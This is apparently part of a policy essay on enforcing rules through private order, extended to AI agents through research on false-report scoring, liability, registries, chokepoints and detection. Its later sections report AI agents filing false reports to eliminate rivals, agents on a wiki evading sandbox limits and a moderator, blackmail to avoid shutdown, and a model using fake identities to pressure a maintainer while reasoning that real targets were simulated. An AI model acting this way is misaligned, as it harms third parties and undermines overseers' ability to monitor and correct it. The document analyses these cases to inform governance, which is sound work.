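Greif also counted the court cases in the secondary sources that Edwards and Ogilvie cite on this point, and found only four disputes about agents in Jewish courts and none in Muslim courts in total. Edwards and Ogilvie answer that the surviving papers can't show how often traders went to court. The objection is fair, since the papers come from a synagogue in Fustat, now part of Cairo, and may well miss cases that Muslim judges heard.

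The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Greif agrees that the traders used courts for some purposes, and Edwards and Ogilvie agree that reputation helped enforce agreements. Goldberg's (2012) book about the same merchants describes them using both gossip and legal mechanisms. The letters are reasonable evidence that the fear of losing business with many people can restrain a distant agent, but much weaker evidence that a group can manage without any courts.

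Abūn's case also shows a danger of relying on reputation, because even an accusation that doesn't hold up can harm a trader nearly as much as a proven one. According to Goldberg, whom Greif quotes, Abūn cleared his name but had little success in keeping or extending his network.

### Diamond dealers and village commons

Lisa Bernstein's 1992 study of New York's diamond trade describes a modern private order. Dealers often agreed valuable sales with a handshake, and members of the Diamond Dealers Club had to take their disputes to its own arbitrators. The arbitrators kept a case secret if the loser paid. If the loser refused, the club publicised the refusal, and diamond exchanges in other countries learned of it too. This is close to the judge's register of unpaid judgments. An important difference is that American courts will generally enforce an arbitrator's award, so the club's members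 could turn to the state even if they seldom needed to.

Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) looked at communities that had shared pastures, forests or irrigation water for generations. Many used *graduated sanctions*, starting with a small penalty and increasing it for repeated or serious breaches. In some Japanese villages, a guard who caught someone breaking the rules of the common land could demand some saké, but the village could cut off a persistent offender.

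Such a light penalty would be useless at a detection rate of 0.1. It can work in a village because neighbours notice most breaches and everyone knows the next penalty will be worse. It also spares a family that broke a rule once in a bad year. Immediate exclusion would also hurt the group, because the other members would lose a trading partner. Ostrom's communities were mostly small and stable, so we can't tell from her cases how much of their success came from the graduated penalties.

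### Where private order fails

A group can grow too large for gossip to keep its members honest. Avinash Dixit's *Lawlessness and Economics* (2004) models traders who gain more from dealing with distant partners but are less likely to hear about those partners' past conduct. Everyone can stay honest if the world is small enough. Beyond a certain size, people are honest only with partners fairly close to them, and further growth can reduce even that range. Middle-sized markets do worst because they are too big for reputation to keep traders honest and too small to justify the cost of formal courts.

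Private order also protects only its members. A price-fixing cartel may punish members who undercut the agreed price, and the better it enforces its rules, the more its customers pay. The firms in the electricity market could agree to shun anyone who reported the banned bidding practice. Their 5 million customers aren't members and can't punish a firm by excluding it.

Some members may be too strong to exclude. Suppose 40 traders each earn $500,000 a year from dealing with one large firm. If it cheats one of them, a boycott costs the other 39 $19.5 million a year, and the firm can offer better terms to the first trader who returns. In theory, the group can punish anyone who deals with a cheat, as Milgrom and colleagues assume in their simplest model. But if the ten largest traders all return to the firm, the group would have to expel them too, and would have little market left.

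### When AI agents can report one another

Members may also use the enforcement system against their competitors. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) tested this in three simulated markets where AI agents could report one another for breaking the rules.

In the first market, 16 to 64 agents advertised products, and 64 simulated users voted for their favourite posts. In the second, two chatbots from a group of 16 to 64 each answered a user's request, and five simulated users picked the better answer. In the third, 4 to 20 agents fished a lake whose stock would collapse if they took too much. The rules came from real documents, such as Meta's advertising standards, OpenAI's usage policies and a United Nations code on fishing. Each simulation lasted up to 15 rounds, and an agent that the system removed earned nothing in the remaining rounds.

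Most of the tests used versions of Qwen3-Next-80B, an open model. Half the agents in each market were "bad". The researchers made some agents bad by training them further on harmful advice and insecure code, neither of which was related to the three markets. They made others bad with instructions that ranged from a command to win at all costs to an explicit suggestion to get rivals removed with false reports.

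At first, any report removed its target. In the advertising and chatbot markets, the agents trained on bad data filed far more false reports than the good agents, and the system removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones. Nobody had told the bad agents to abuse the reporting system. One wrote that it would report a competitor whose speaker advertisement might be taking its customers.

In the fishing market, the same kind of agent mostly reported real violations, probably because it gained from stopping others from overfishing. But agents told to win by any means filed so many false reports that the market collapsed within three rounds. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B showed the same overall pattern after similar training on bad data.

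### Scoring the reporters

Ye and Steinhardt then compared four ways to handle reports more carefully. The simplest had a small AI model check each report and remove the target only if the model found a clear violation. The second also removed the reporter if the check failed. The other two gave each reporter a reliability score of

(2 + u)/(3 + u + c)

where u is the number of its reports that the checker upheld and c is a penalty for rejected ones. A new agent starts at 2/3. The checker examines an accused agent only when the scores behind the reports against it add up to at least 2/3, so unreliable reporters lose their influence.

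In the basic version, each false report adds 1 to c, so an agent can make a third of its reports false indefinitely without falling below 2/3. In the escalating version, the first false report adds 3, the second 6, the third 9 and so on. After two false reports, an agent needs 18 upheld reports to get back to 2/3, compared with four in the basic version. Out of 300 reports, an agent that always stays at or above 2/3 can file 100 false ones under the basic version but only nine under the escalating one.

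The table shows how well each method distinguished violators from compliant agents, averaged over eight runs. A score of 1 means the method did no better than removing agents at random.

| Method | Trained on bad data: adverts | Chatbots | Fishing | Told to file false reports: adverts | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove every reported agent | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
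| Check each report | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 1.34 | 1.36 | 0.92 |
| Check, and remove failed reporters | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 3.00 | 6.83 | 2.45 |
| Basic reliability score | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.63 | 1.62 | 1.56 |
| Escalating reliability score | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.94 | 1.83 | 2.23 |

Removing reporters that fail a check works very well when bad agents lie constantly. It works badly when they lie less often, because it also removes good agents that made an honest mistake or were misjudged by the checker. The escalating score came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of market and bad agent, and in eight of them it used less computing than checking every report. The best method removed about half as many compliant agents as the original system while removing the same share of violators.

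Small differences in the table probably mean little. In a separate comparison with four runs per setting, the escalating score got 3.40 in the advertising market with agents trained on bad data, compared with 2.76 in the table.

The labels behind the scores also contain errors. A second AI model judged which agents had broken the rules, and the researchers compared its judgments with those of a stronger model. The second model missed between 20% and 24% of the violators that the stronger model found. In the chatbot market, it also flagged about 18% of the agents that the stronger model cleared. Some reports that counted as false were therefore probably true. This should affect good and bad agents alike, so it wouldn't easily explain the large gap between them.

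The study measures whether a system removes the right agents, so it doesn't show whether the threat of removal made any agent behave better. It also left out attacks on the checking model and gave removed agents no way to return. In a real market, an agent whose score had fallen to 1/6 could come back under a new name with a score of 2/3, so the strength of the escalating penalty depends on how well the system prevents agents from changing identities. Groups of agents might also build up good scores and then report a rival together. In the study, some bad agents already sent private messages asking others to file reports. The case for penalising repeated false reports is strong, but copying the exact formula would be premature.

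### What to verify before relying on private order

- **The members with the shortest futures still have more to lose than to gain.** A trader who will retire in two years loses only about $6.8 million by exclusion, even with d at 0.9. The group could hold a deposit from such members or limit the size of their deals.
- **News of a breach reaches the people who would have to act on it.** The designer can ask a random sample of members whom the group last excluded, and why. If most don't know, a central register is worth its cost.
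- **A new name costs more than a breach gains.** The designer should try to rejoin under a second identity and add up the fees, the delay and the worse terms.
- **The group has excluded a large member before, and the others stayed away.** Expelling small members proves little about a firm on which everyone depends.
- **False accusers lose something, and the accused can answer.** If members vote on expulsions, nobody should be able to borrow a majority just long enough to cast the votes, as the attacker did in the Beanstalk takeover.
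- **The people whom a breach would harm belong to the group.** If they don't, they need an outside enforcer, or at least the right to file complaints that the group must answer in public.

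## Finding what can be taken from an AI agent

Expulsion from a market punishes a trader who wants to keep trading, a fine hurts somebody who has other uses for the money, and prison hurts somebody who values freedom. An AI agent may have no such interests. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) finds only limited, though growing, evidence that current agents pursue self-interest, which is the main reason human agents let down the people they work for. Kolt warns that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement may also fail with agents that act at great speed and make decisions nobody can interpret.

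A developer could give an agent the interests it lacks, for example by training it to protect its bank balance or keep itself running. Fines and shutdowns would then matter to the agent, but it would also have a reason to hide its money and resist being shut down. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites experiments in which AI models attempted blackmail to avoid a shutdown. It therefore seems unwise to give an agent these interests just to make penalties effective.

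Taking away something an agent needs to act, such as computing power, can stop it even if it has no interests. Criminologists call this *incapacitation*. Deterrence works only if somebody foresees the loss and wants to avoid it, though this can be the agent's owner. A designer should therefore look both for things the agent can't work without and for things the owner would hate to lose.

### What an agent needs in order to act

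| What to take | Who holds it | How fast the holder can cut it | How the agent or its owner might replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | A cloud company, or whoever owns the machine | Minutes for a rented machine, but days or weeks for a private one that police must find | Another provider, a home computer or hijacked machines |
| Access to the model | The developer or a company that hosts the model | Seconds | A new account, a rival's model or a downloaded one |
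| Accounts, such as email or trading | The platform | Minutes | A new account under another name |
| Money | A bank or payment company, or whoever knows the key to a crypto wallet | Hours if the bank cooperates, weeks if a court must order it | Another bank, crypto or an accomplice's account |
| Credentials, such as passwords and digital certificates | Whoever issued them | Seconds, once the issuer knows which to cancel | Theft, or borrowing from another agent |
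| Permission to run | The owner, and a regulator or exchange if the activity needs a licence | Minutes for the owner, months for a licence the owner fights to keep | A new owner or another country |

The last column often matters more than the third. Suppose a trading agent earns its owner $100,000 a day through an account on the exchange, and a replacement account takes three days and $50,000 in fees. Closing the account costs the owner only $350,000. If the operator detects one breach in ten, the expected loss is $35,000, far less than the $10 million that a firm gains by breaking the bidding ban. To deter the breach by closing accounts alone, the operator would have to keep the owner off the exchange for about 1,000 days. Similarly, a developer can cancel access to a model in seconds, but this has little effect if the owner can switch to a rival's model the same afternoon.

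### The agents on a German wiki

An enforcer also has to know which agent to cut off and whose it is. In the spring of 2026, AI agents began posting on DseWiki, a German-language programming wiki with only 20 edits in the previous ten years. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, the report by the researchers who found the posts, counts about 18,000. The agents used 3,700 different names, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026).

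The agents were working on a timed task that involved looking up facts on the web. Their developer had meant them to read web pages but not write on them. They found a way to write anyway, and used the wiki to share answers and ways around their restrictions.

Nobody can tell from the 3,700 names how many agents took part, because an agent can use many names or share one with other agents. Banning the names would have done little good, since an agent could have made up a new one.

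Deleting the pages didn't work either. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) dates a human moderator's first clean-up to 2 June, but the agents made about 13,000 edits in the week after 16 June. When they noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they made backup copies with names beginning "ZZZ". Internet addresses linked to OpenAI first visited the wiki on 21 June, and the posts stopped the next day, apart from a brief return in July. If OpenAI stopped the agents, as collusion.wiki suggests, it succeeded because it controlled the computing they ran on, whereas the moderator controlled only the pages.

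Investigators found it much easier to identify the company behind the agents than any single agent. Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026) reports that about half the names used suggested a link to OpenAI, and that server logs pointed to Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses. OpenAI employees also appeared to have visited the site repeatedly after the episode. The first two clues are weak alone, because anyone can type "OpenAIResearcher" or rent a Microsoft server. Together with the visits, they were good evidence that the agents were OpenAI's, which the company confirmed after publication.

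*OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI hasn't said what it knew or when. Two people told Reuters that officials had known for weeks. Others said that legal advisers were among those who resisted a wider investigation, but OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged one. The researchers couldn't tell whether the task was part of training or testing, because they could see only what the agents wrote on the wiki. It is also unclear how so many agents settled on the same obscure site.

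The number of other sites is also uncertain. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how volunteers soon found more, and Reuters' *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Used At Least 10 More Sites For Unauthorized Communications* (2026) cites six sets of investigators who together found more than ten. Many of the investigators matched usernames or strings of text across sites. Their counts differed, and Reuters could not verify every claim. In October, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, said that agents it believed were OpenAI's had edited its wikis without approval. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) reports that the foundation said the agents' traffic "may have contributed" to a partial outage in May. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports that the foundation described some of the agents only as "likely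 operated by OpenAI".

A developer can answer most of these questions from its own records, so requiring developers to disclose incidents is probably the easiest way to identify whose agents caused them. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the worst within two days. The European Commission received a report about the wiki but wouldn't say when. Nolan reports that no US law required OpenAI to disclose the incident.

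### Making owners and developers pay

A victim who sues over harm done by an AI agent must show that the agent caused it and that the defendant owned or developed the agent. Under ordinary negligence law, the victim must also show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. *Strict liability* removes this requirement, so the owner pays for the agent's breaches even if the owner was careful.

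Strict liability is useful because instructions to agents are often vague. Kolt gives the example of a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. If the agent cheats customers, the user can truthfully say that nobody told it to. Under negligence, a court must decide what precautions the user should have taken, but under strict liability it only has to decide whose agent it was. Strict liability therefore gives the user a reason to write better instructions. Californian law does not go as far as strict liability, but since January 2026 it has barred developers and users from arguing in their defence that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

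The owner chooses the agent's instructions and tools, but only the developer can change its training or notice the same fault across thousands of customers. A law can make both liable for the full harm and let them divide the cost by contract. Suppose an owner with $1 million in assets runs an agent that has a one in ten chance of causing $20 million in harm that a court traces to it. If the harm occurs and only the owner is liable, at least $19 million goes uncompensated. If the developer must cover that shortfall, its expected loss on this customer is $1.9 million, so it has a strong reason to charge more, restrict the agent's tools or refuse the business.

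Owner liability also avoids the question of what the agent wants. Arbel and colleagues still think it insufficient, because agents increasingly make decisions that no human reviews. An owner who would have to pay $20 million for a harm will try to prevent it, but may not know how. This objection is strongest for long-running agents with broad powers, but even then the owner can withhold those powers, which is often the most important precaution.

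### Registered agents and companies run by agents

A register of agents would make owners easier to find. The owner proves their identity to a registrar, which issues a digital certificate. The agent uses the certificate to sign its orders, and anybody who deals with it can check that the signature is valid and that the registrar hasn't cancelled the certificate. If something goes wrong, a court can ask the registrar for the owner's name. Banks already have to identify their customers for much the same reason.

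Arbel and colleagues call the link between an AI's action and a human *thin identity*. They argue that courts also need *thick identity*, the ability to distinguish separate agents with stable goals, so that a penalty falls on the agent that caused the harm. In their opening story, a household's AI assistant makes 17 copies of itself to improve a slow internet connection, and the copies recruit agents built on other models. Months later, the FBI arrives because the home has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the AI agents no longer exist, and nobody can identify the one that approved connecting to that network.

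Their remedy for both problems is the *A-corp* (algorithmic corporation), a company that humans own and AI agents run. It can hold property, sign contracts and be sued in its own name. The owner gives the company's certificate to an AI manager, which can pass limited permissions to other agents, such as the right to spend $500 on computing. Every action that carries the certificate can be traced to the company and its owners.

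The argument for thick identity depends on what the A-corp owns. Agents need money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, and the A-corp would hold both. A manager may lose these assets if it shares control with an agent whose goals differ from its own, so it has a reason to check agents carefully first. A-corps with careless managers run out of money and disappear. Arbel and colleagues argue that, over time, each surviving A-corp will behave like a single agent with steady goals. Courts can then deter an A-corp by taking assets it needs for those goals, even if none of its agents cares about the law.

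This is an ingenious answer to the problem of missing interests, since it needs only agents that pursue long-term goals, but several steps look doubtful. The sorting works partly by letting A-corps fail, and some will have harmed people before they do. The survivors may also be those that keep their assets out of a court's reach. Like the automated companies in Argentina's bill, an A-corp can pay only what it owns, so its owners may gain by keeping little in it. Rewarding agents for accumulating money and computing power could also encourage the self-interest that makes them harder to shut down.

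An agent can also act without the certificate, and such an action doesn't legally count as the A-corp's. This rule works for loans, because no lender would accept an unsigned contract. But an agent doesn't need a certificate to break into a server, and the victim may be unable to connect the break-in to any company. Arbel and colleagues expect that voluntary adoption won't be enough and turn to legal mandates. To close this gap, a mandate would have to cover computing providers, so that an agent without a certificate can't easily run and the provider's records show which A-corp rented each machine.

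### Requiring capital and refusing service

A register of owners doesn't help when an agent has no owner. Tyler Cowen and Sonia Farrell Pearson call an agent *untethered* if nobody can usefully trace its actions to a legally accountable person or institution. The agent's creator may have died, or its owner on paper may be an empty shell company. In an essay of 18 August 2026, which Broughel summarises, they suggest requiring such agents to hold capital that they would lose if they behaved badly.

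Since nobody can order an untethered agent to do anything, the rule would apply to the companies it deals with. Computing providers, payment companies and other firms would face liability if they served an agent without registration and capital. Cowen and Pearson compare such an agent to a ship without a nationality, which ports can refuse. The agent could stay outside the system, but it would struggle to buy anything.

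Copying creates a problem for any fixed amount of capital. Suppose every trading agent must hold $2 million. The bidding firm can give one copy the job of breaking the ban, and at a detection rate of 0.1 it risks an average of $200,000 to gain $10 million. The exchange could instead limit what each agent can do according to its capital. Becker's condition then sets the minimum capital K, with g as the most an agent could gain within its trading limits and p as the chance of detection:

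K ≥ g/p

An agent with $2 million could then trade only on a scale where a breach gains at most $200,000. Splitting the work among copies would no longer help the firm, because gaining $10 million would take 50 such agents with $100 million between them, the same capital that a single large agent would need.

Denton, in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, argues for enforcing such rules through banks and payment companies. Payments are easy to measure, and most pass through a few large companies that can see and block them. Possible rules include registering the wallets that agents control, limiting what an agent may buy or how much it may spend, and flagging unusual payments. Authorities could also prepare to cut off agents' financial access in high-risk situations, which Denton calls a de facto "kill switch", and restore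 it if the danger proved smaller than they feared.

The switch works better against commercial harm than against other kinds. Denton argues that AI systems can't act at a meaningful scale without financial access, but the agents on the German wiki posted thousands of messages without any reported spending. Spending limits also don't prevent small mistakes. Denton cites an OpenAI agent that bought a journalist a dozen eggs for $31 without asking for confirmation.

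Governments can abuse this kind of *chokepoint*, a service that the governed party needs and can be denied. Broughel gives the example of Operation Choke Point, in which the US Justice Department pressed banks from 2013 to 2017 to stop dealing with some legal trades, including payday lending and gun sales. Later, a banking regulator sent letters urging banks to hold off on serving crypto clients. Broughel considers chokepoints a standard and sometimes unavoidable tool, but objects that regulators quietly targeted lawful businesses that no statute let them target openly. A defensible scheme would use public law to restrict conduct that nobody defends.

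Public law may not prevent banks from being too cautious. Suppose a bank earns $2 a year from a small agent's account and faces a one in 10,000 chance of a $50,000 penalty for serving an agent that later proves to be unregistered. The expected penalty is $5, so the bank closes the account even though the agent is almost certainly honest. A designer can make such closures less likely by shielding banks from the penalty if they made a specified check, and by giving owners written reasons for a refusal and a quick appeal.

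Broughel also suggests a small fee on each agent transaction, collected by computing and payment companies, to discourage abuse that depends on high volume. A penny a message would make ten million spam messages cost $100,000. But it would have added only $180 to the cost of the 18,000 wiki posts, so a fee can't replace the power to stop an agent.

### Licences built into chips

Banks and cloud companies can make mistakes or take bribes, so some researchers want the computer chip itself to enforce permission to run. *Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 report from the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, describes such mechanisms. In a typical design, the chip accepts a licence only if it carries a valid digital signature from the licensing authority. The licence covers a fixed period or amount of computing. When it runs out, the chip slows down or stops until the operator installs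 a new licence, so the authority can restrict the chip by refusing to renew.

Like the spikes in Hurwicz's car park, this mechanism works without a guard. But the chip can't detect which agent is running on it. If a cloud company runs 100 customers' agents on the same group of chips, letting the licence lapse punishes all of them. The mechanism is also slow, because with monthly licences an agent can keep running for an average of 15 days after the authority decides to stop it. Existing chips without the mechanism would stay in use for years, and skilled owners might disable it on new ones.

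The authority that signs the licences would be able to cut off anyone who uses advanced computing, so Broughel's concern about abuse is more serious here than it is for banks. Chip licences look more useful as a reserve power over large data centres than as a penalty for individual agents.

### Four ways around these controls

A court can freeze a bank account, but it usually can't move money out of a crypto wallet without the key, so a neutral party needs to hold an agent's capital, as with a firm's bond. Denton points out that agents still have to exchange crypto for ordinary money to buy most things, and regulators can watch those exchanges. Companies that issue crypto tokens tied to the dollar can also often freeze them. A wallet doesn't stop a court from seizing an owner's house or business, and it doesn't affect chip licences.

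**Downloaded models.** A developer can't cut off or correct copies of a model it has published, so developer liability is harder to justify, although liability might encourage more careful testing before release. Registration and capital rules still work if the agent needs a cloud company or bank. Chip licences could stop a downloaded model that needs a data centre, but not one small enough for a home computer.

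An agent using a stolen certificate looks like a registered, well-capitalised customer, so a court that relied on the register would pursue the victim of the theft. The agents that broke into Hugging Face used stolen credentials, and their activity went undetected for more than a week, according to Reuters. Certificates that expire within hours, or work only on one machine, limit the damage. Courts should treat a certificate as evidence of who acted and let its owner prove that it was stolen.

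**Copies.** Stopping one copy of an agent leaves the others running, and blocking every copy of a popular model would cut off millions of innocent users. A better target is the set of agents that share an owner and instructions. The registrar can issue each copy its own certificate under the owner's certificate, so that an exchange can cancel one or all of them. An unregistered copy escapes this unless computing providers refuse to run it.

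Owner liability works best for wallets and copies, if someone can identify a solvent owner. None of the six proposals does much about an anonymous person who runs a small downloaded model on a home computer and pays for things with stolen accounts. Cowen and Pearson concede that their rule would mainly catch agents that were "mostly law-abiding to begin with".

### A table to fill in for a given agent

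The middle column describes an imaginary trading agent owned by the bidding firm. The agent earns the firm $100,000 a day, and the firm's parent company has guaranteed a $100 million payment to the exchange if the agent breaks the ban.

| Question | The bidding firm's agent | Your agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays if it causes harm? | The firm, then its parent company | |
| What connects its actions to that owner? | A certificate on every bid, which expires daily | |
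| Who can stop its computing, and how fast? | The cloud company, in 10 minutes | |
| How soon could it run elsewhere? | Two days, on a downloaded model | |
| Who can close its accounts and cancel its credentials? | The exchange, at once | |
| How long would new accounts take? | Six weeks | |
| How much money can the enforcer collect without the owner's help? | $100 million, from the parent's guarantor bank | |
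| What would the owner lose in total if caught? | $100 million + 42 days × $100,000 = $104.2 million | |
| What must the owner stand to lose? | $10 million ÷ 0.1 = $100 million | |
| How many copies are there, and can one decision stop them all? | 12, all under one owner's certificate | |
| How much harm could it do before anyone stops it? | One day's trading, about $200,000 | |
| What could it still do after losing all of this? | Trade through another member's stolen login | |

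The times should come from a drill, because a contract may promise a shutdown in ten minutes even if nobody answers the phone at night. If the owner would lose less in total than the scheme requires, the enforcer can ask for a larger guarantee or reduce what the agent may trade. An agent that could do unacceptable harm before anyone stops it needs tighter limits from the start, however much its owner could pay afterwards.

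## Keeping enforcement ahead of AI capability

The answers in a table like this go out of date. A newer model may find more profitable breaches, hide them better and move to another machine faster, while the enforcer has the same staff and maximum fine as last year. A scheme can therefore stop deterring breaches even if its rules haven't changed.

### The deterrence condition as a race

The penalty that just deters a breach is the gain divided by the probability of detection, g/p. Suppose the market operator has raised detection from 0.1 to 0.2, so that the $50 million cap just deters a breach worth $10 million. If the gain is then multiplied by a every year and the probability of detection by b, the penalty needed after t years is

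f(t) = (g/p) × (a/b)ᵗ

The table assumes that better AI doubles the gain each year.

| Years from now | Gain from a breach | Penalty needed if detection halves each year | Penalty needed if detection stays at 0.2 | Detection needed under the $50 million cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 million | $50 million | $50 million | 0.2 |
| 1 | $20 million | $200 million | $100 million | 0.4 |
| 2 | $40 million | $800 million | $200 million | 0.8 |
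| 3 | $80 million | $3.2 billion | $400 million | Impossible |

Better detection isn't enough by itself. Even an operator that caught every breach could deter gains only up to $50 million, and the gain passes that figure after about two years and four months. The cap also has to rise, and legislatures are slow. If a new cap takes two years to pass and then stays in force for another two, it has to be high enough to deter breaches four years from now. That requires a cap of $800 million if the detection rate holds steady and $12.8 billion if it keeps halving. Few firms could pay the larger sum, so the operator should first try to stop detection from falling.

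A safety margin gives the operator time. If the expected penalty is twice the gain, the margin lasts a year when detection holds steady and six months when detection halves. The operator should review the scheme more than once in that period.

The growth rates are assumptions. The size of the electricity market limits what anyone can gain by cheating in it, and the operator can use AI too. It is therefore necessary to measure both the operator's ability to enforce the rules and participants' ability to get around them.

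### How fast capability is growing

The best-known measure of AI capability is METR's *time horizon*. METR works out how long a skilled person would need for each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, has AI models attempt them, and fits a curve relating each model's success rate to task length. The horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Task length is measured in human working time, so a model with a horizon of 27 hours may finish a 27-hour task much sooner.

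*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the time horizons of the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. It finds that horizons double about every 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year. If the gain from a breach grew at the same rate, the operator would need a $500 million fine within a year, even if detection stayed the same. But nobody has shown that gains follow time horizons, and a model that can do ten times as much work won't necessarily gain ten times as much from a breach.

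The measure has attracted criticism. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the measured human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. This is fairly reassuring for the race between enforcement and capability, which depends mostly on the rate of growth. However, this check couldn't test whether METR had timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time.

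A more serious doubt is whether the horizons describe ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's chart with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times longer than the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times longer than the one inside Google. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts those internal horizons at only about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong) reports that the research organisation Epoch AI tried six leading models on its own work and none met its standard for employees.

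This gap may favour offenders. An agent that breaks into a server or profits from a forbidden bid can easily tell whether it has succeeded, so these breaches resemble the tasks on which AI has improved fastest. An inspector often needs judgement to decide whether an unusual bid broke the rules. In one of METR's new tests, models designed AI evaluations for METR's use, and Faisal reports that none was good enough. But an offender also needs judgement to guess what the enforcer will notice.

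A 50% success rate is also more useful to an offender than to an inspector. An agent that succeeds half the time and tries five times has a 97% chance of at least one success. But an operator that notices each attempt with probability 0.2 has a 67% chance of noticing at least one of the five. Recording and penalising failed attempts removes much of the benefit of trying again.

### How well enforcers are doing

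Enforcement has no equivalent of METR's chart. In a study of how to detect AI-run cyberattacks, Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) say that policymakers have no empirical basis for judging the threat. They describe a September 2025 attack in which a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used the company's Claude Code agent against about 30 organisations, with AI doing 80% to 90% of the work.

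They expect such attacks to become harder to detect for three reasons. Older automated attacks repeat themselves, so defenders who recognise one can block the rest, but an agent can change its behaviour each time. An attacker can also divide the work among models from different companies, so that no company sees enough to become suspicious. And agents could attack many organisations at once, leaving investigators with more alarms than they can read.

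Mittelsteadt and colleagues nevertheless think that modest improvements in detection could sharply reduce attackers' chances, partly because many attacks take several steps. If an attack has ten steps and defenders notice each with probability 0.05, they have a 40% chance of noticing at least one. Doubling the probability to 0.1 raises that chance to 65%. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent, but an agent that knows how to evade one monitor may evade it every time, so there is good reason to use several kinds of monitor. Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose identity certificates for agents, AI that sorts alarms, a shared exchange for warnings, and *honeypots*, which are decoy systems that no legitimate user has reason to visit.

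Some of the most useful evidence from real attacks comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports the NCSC's 24 November finding that AI-assisted attacks had increased since September, helped by cheap open models. The attackers were faster and more persistent but exploited no new kind of weakness. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the NCSC believes good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

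A week later, the NCSC warned of "a significant step up in cyber capability". Two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. The two statements are compatible, because the first is about what attackers had done and the second is about what the strongest models can do. The November finding also covers only detected attacks. It is good evidence that most organisations should fix ordinary weaknesses first, but it is only weak evidence that ordinary precautions will be enough next year.

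### Investigators with AI

AI also helps the people looking for breaches. After discovering four incidents in which Claude had reached real systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic searched its records for others. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed them. Human investigators could hardly have read that many. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

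Finding all four known cases is only a small test of the search. A method that misses about half of all such incidents would still find all four roughly one time in 20. The four also came from tests built by the same outside partner, so they may be unusually similar. Claude was also reviewing the conduct of other copies of Claude, which might share its blind spots. Anthropic could have tested the search more rigorously by hiding a few hundred invented incidents of different kinds among the transcripts.

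Defenders also use AI to repair software. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the volunteers and companies behind Linux, a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month. The NCSC's head, Richard Horne, credited AI with helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever, but still expected a large rise in attacks. A repair protects only the users who install it, and an attacker may need to find only one user who hasn't installed it.

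### The incidents of July 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took a cybersecurity test run by AISI. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer didn't accept the code, and AISI (2026) found no real-world harm.

On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unexpected data leaving a test system. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that investigators then reviewed 122 runs of the same challenge and found unauthorised actions against real people or organisations in ten. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, and it accepted that its choices had partly enabled the behaviour. The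 rates are therefore weak evidence of how often the same models would do this in ordinary use.

AISI detected the incident and easily attributed it, mainly because it controlled the systems and had kept complete records. The maintainer, by contrast, saw only what looked like several people asking for a change. AISI published an incident report within a week and then strengthened its test environment and monitoring, which are useful consequences but not penalties.

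The later investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), found that in simulated repeats of the test, the model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were part of a simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. A fine is unlikely to deter an agent that has convinced itself nothing around it is real, because the fine would seem unreal too. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that such justifications could also mislead anyone who monitors an agent by reading its reasoning. They found similar results in models from other developers.

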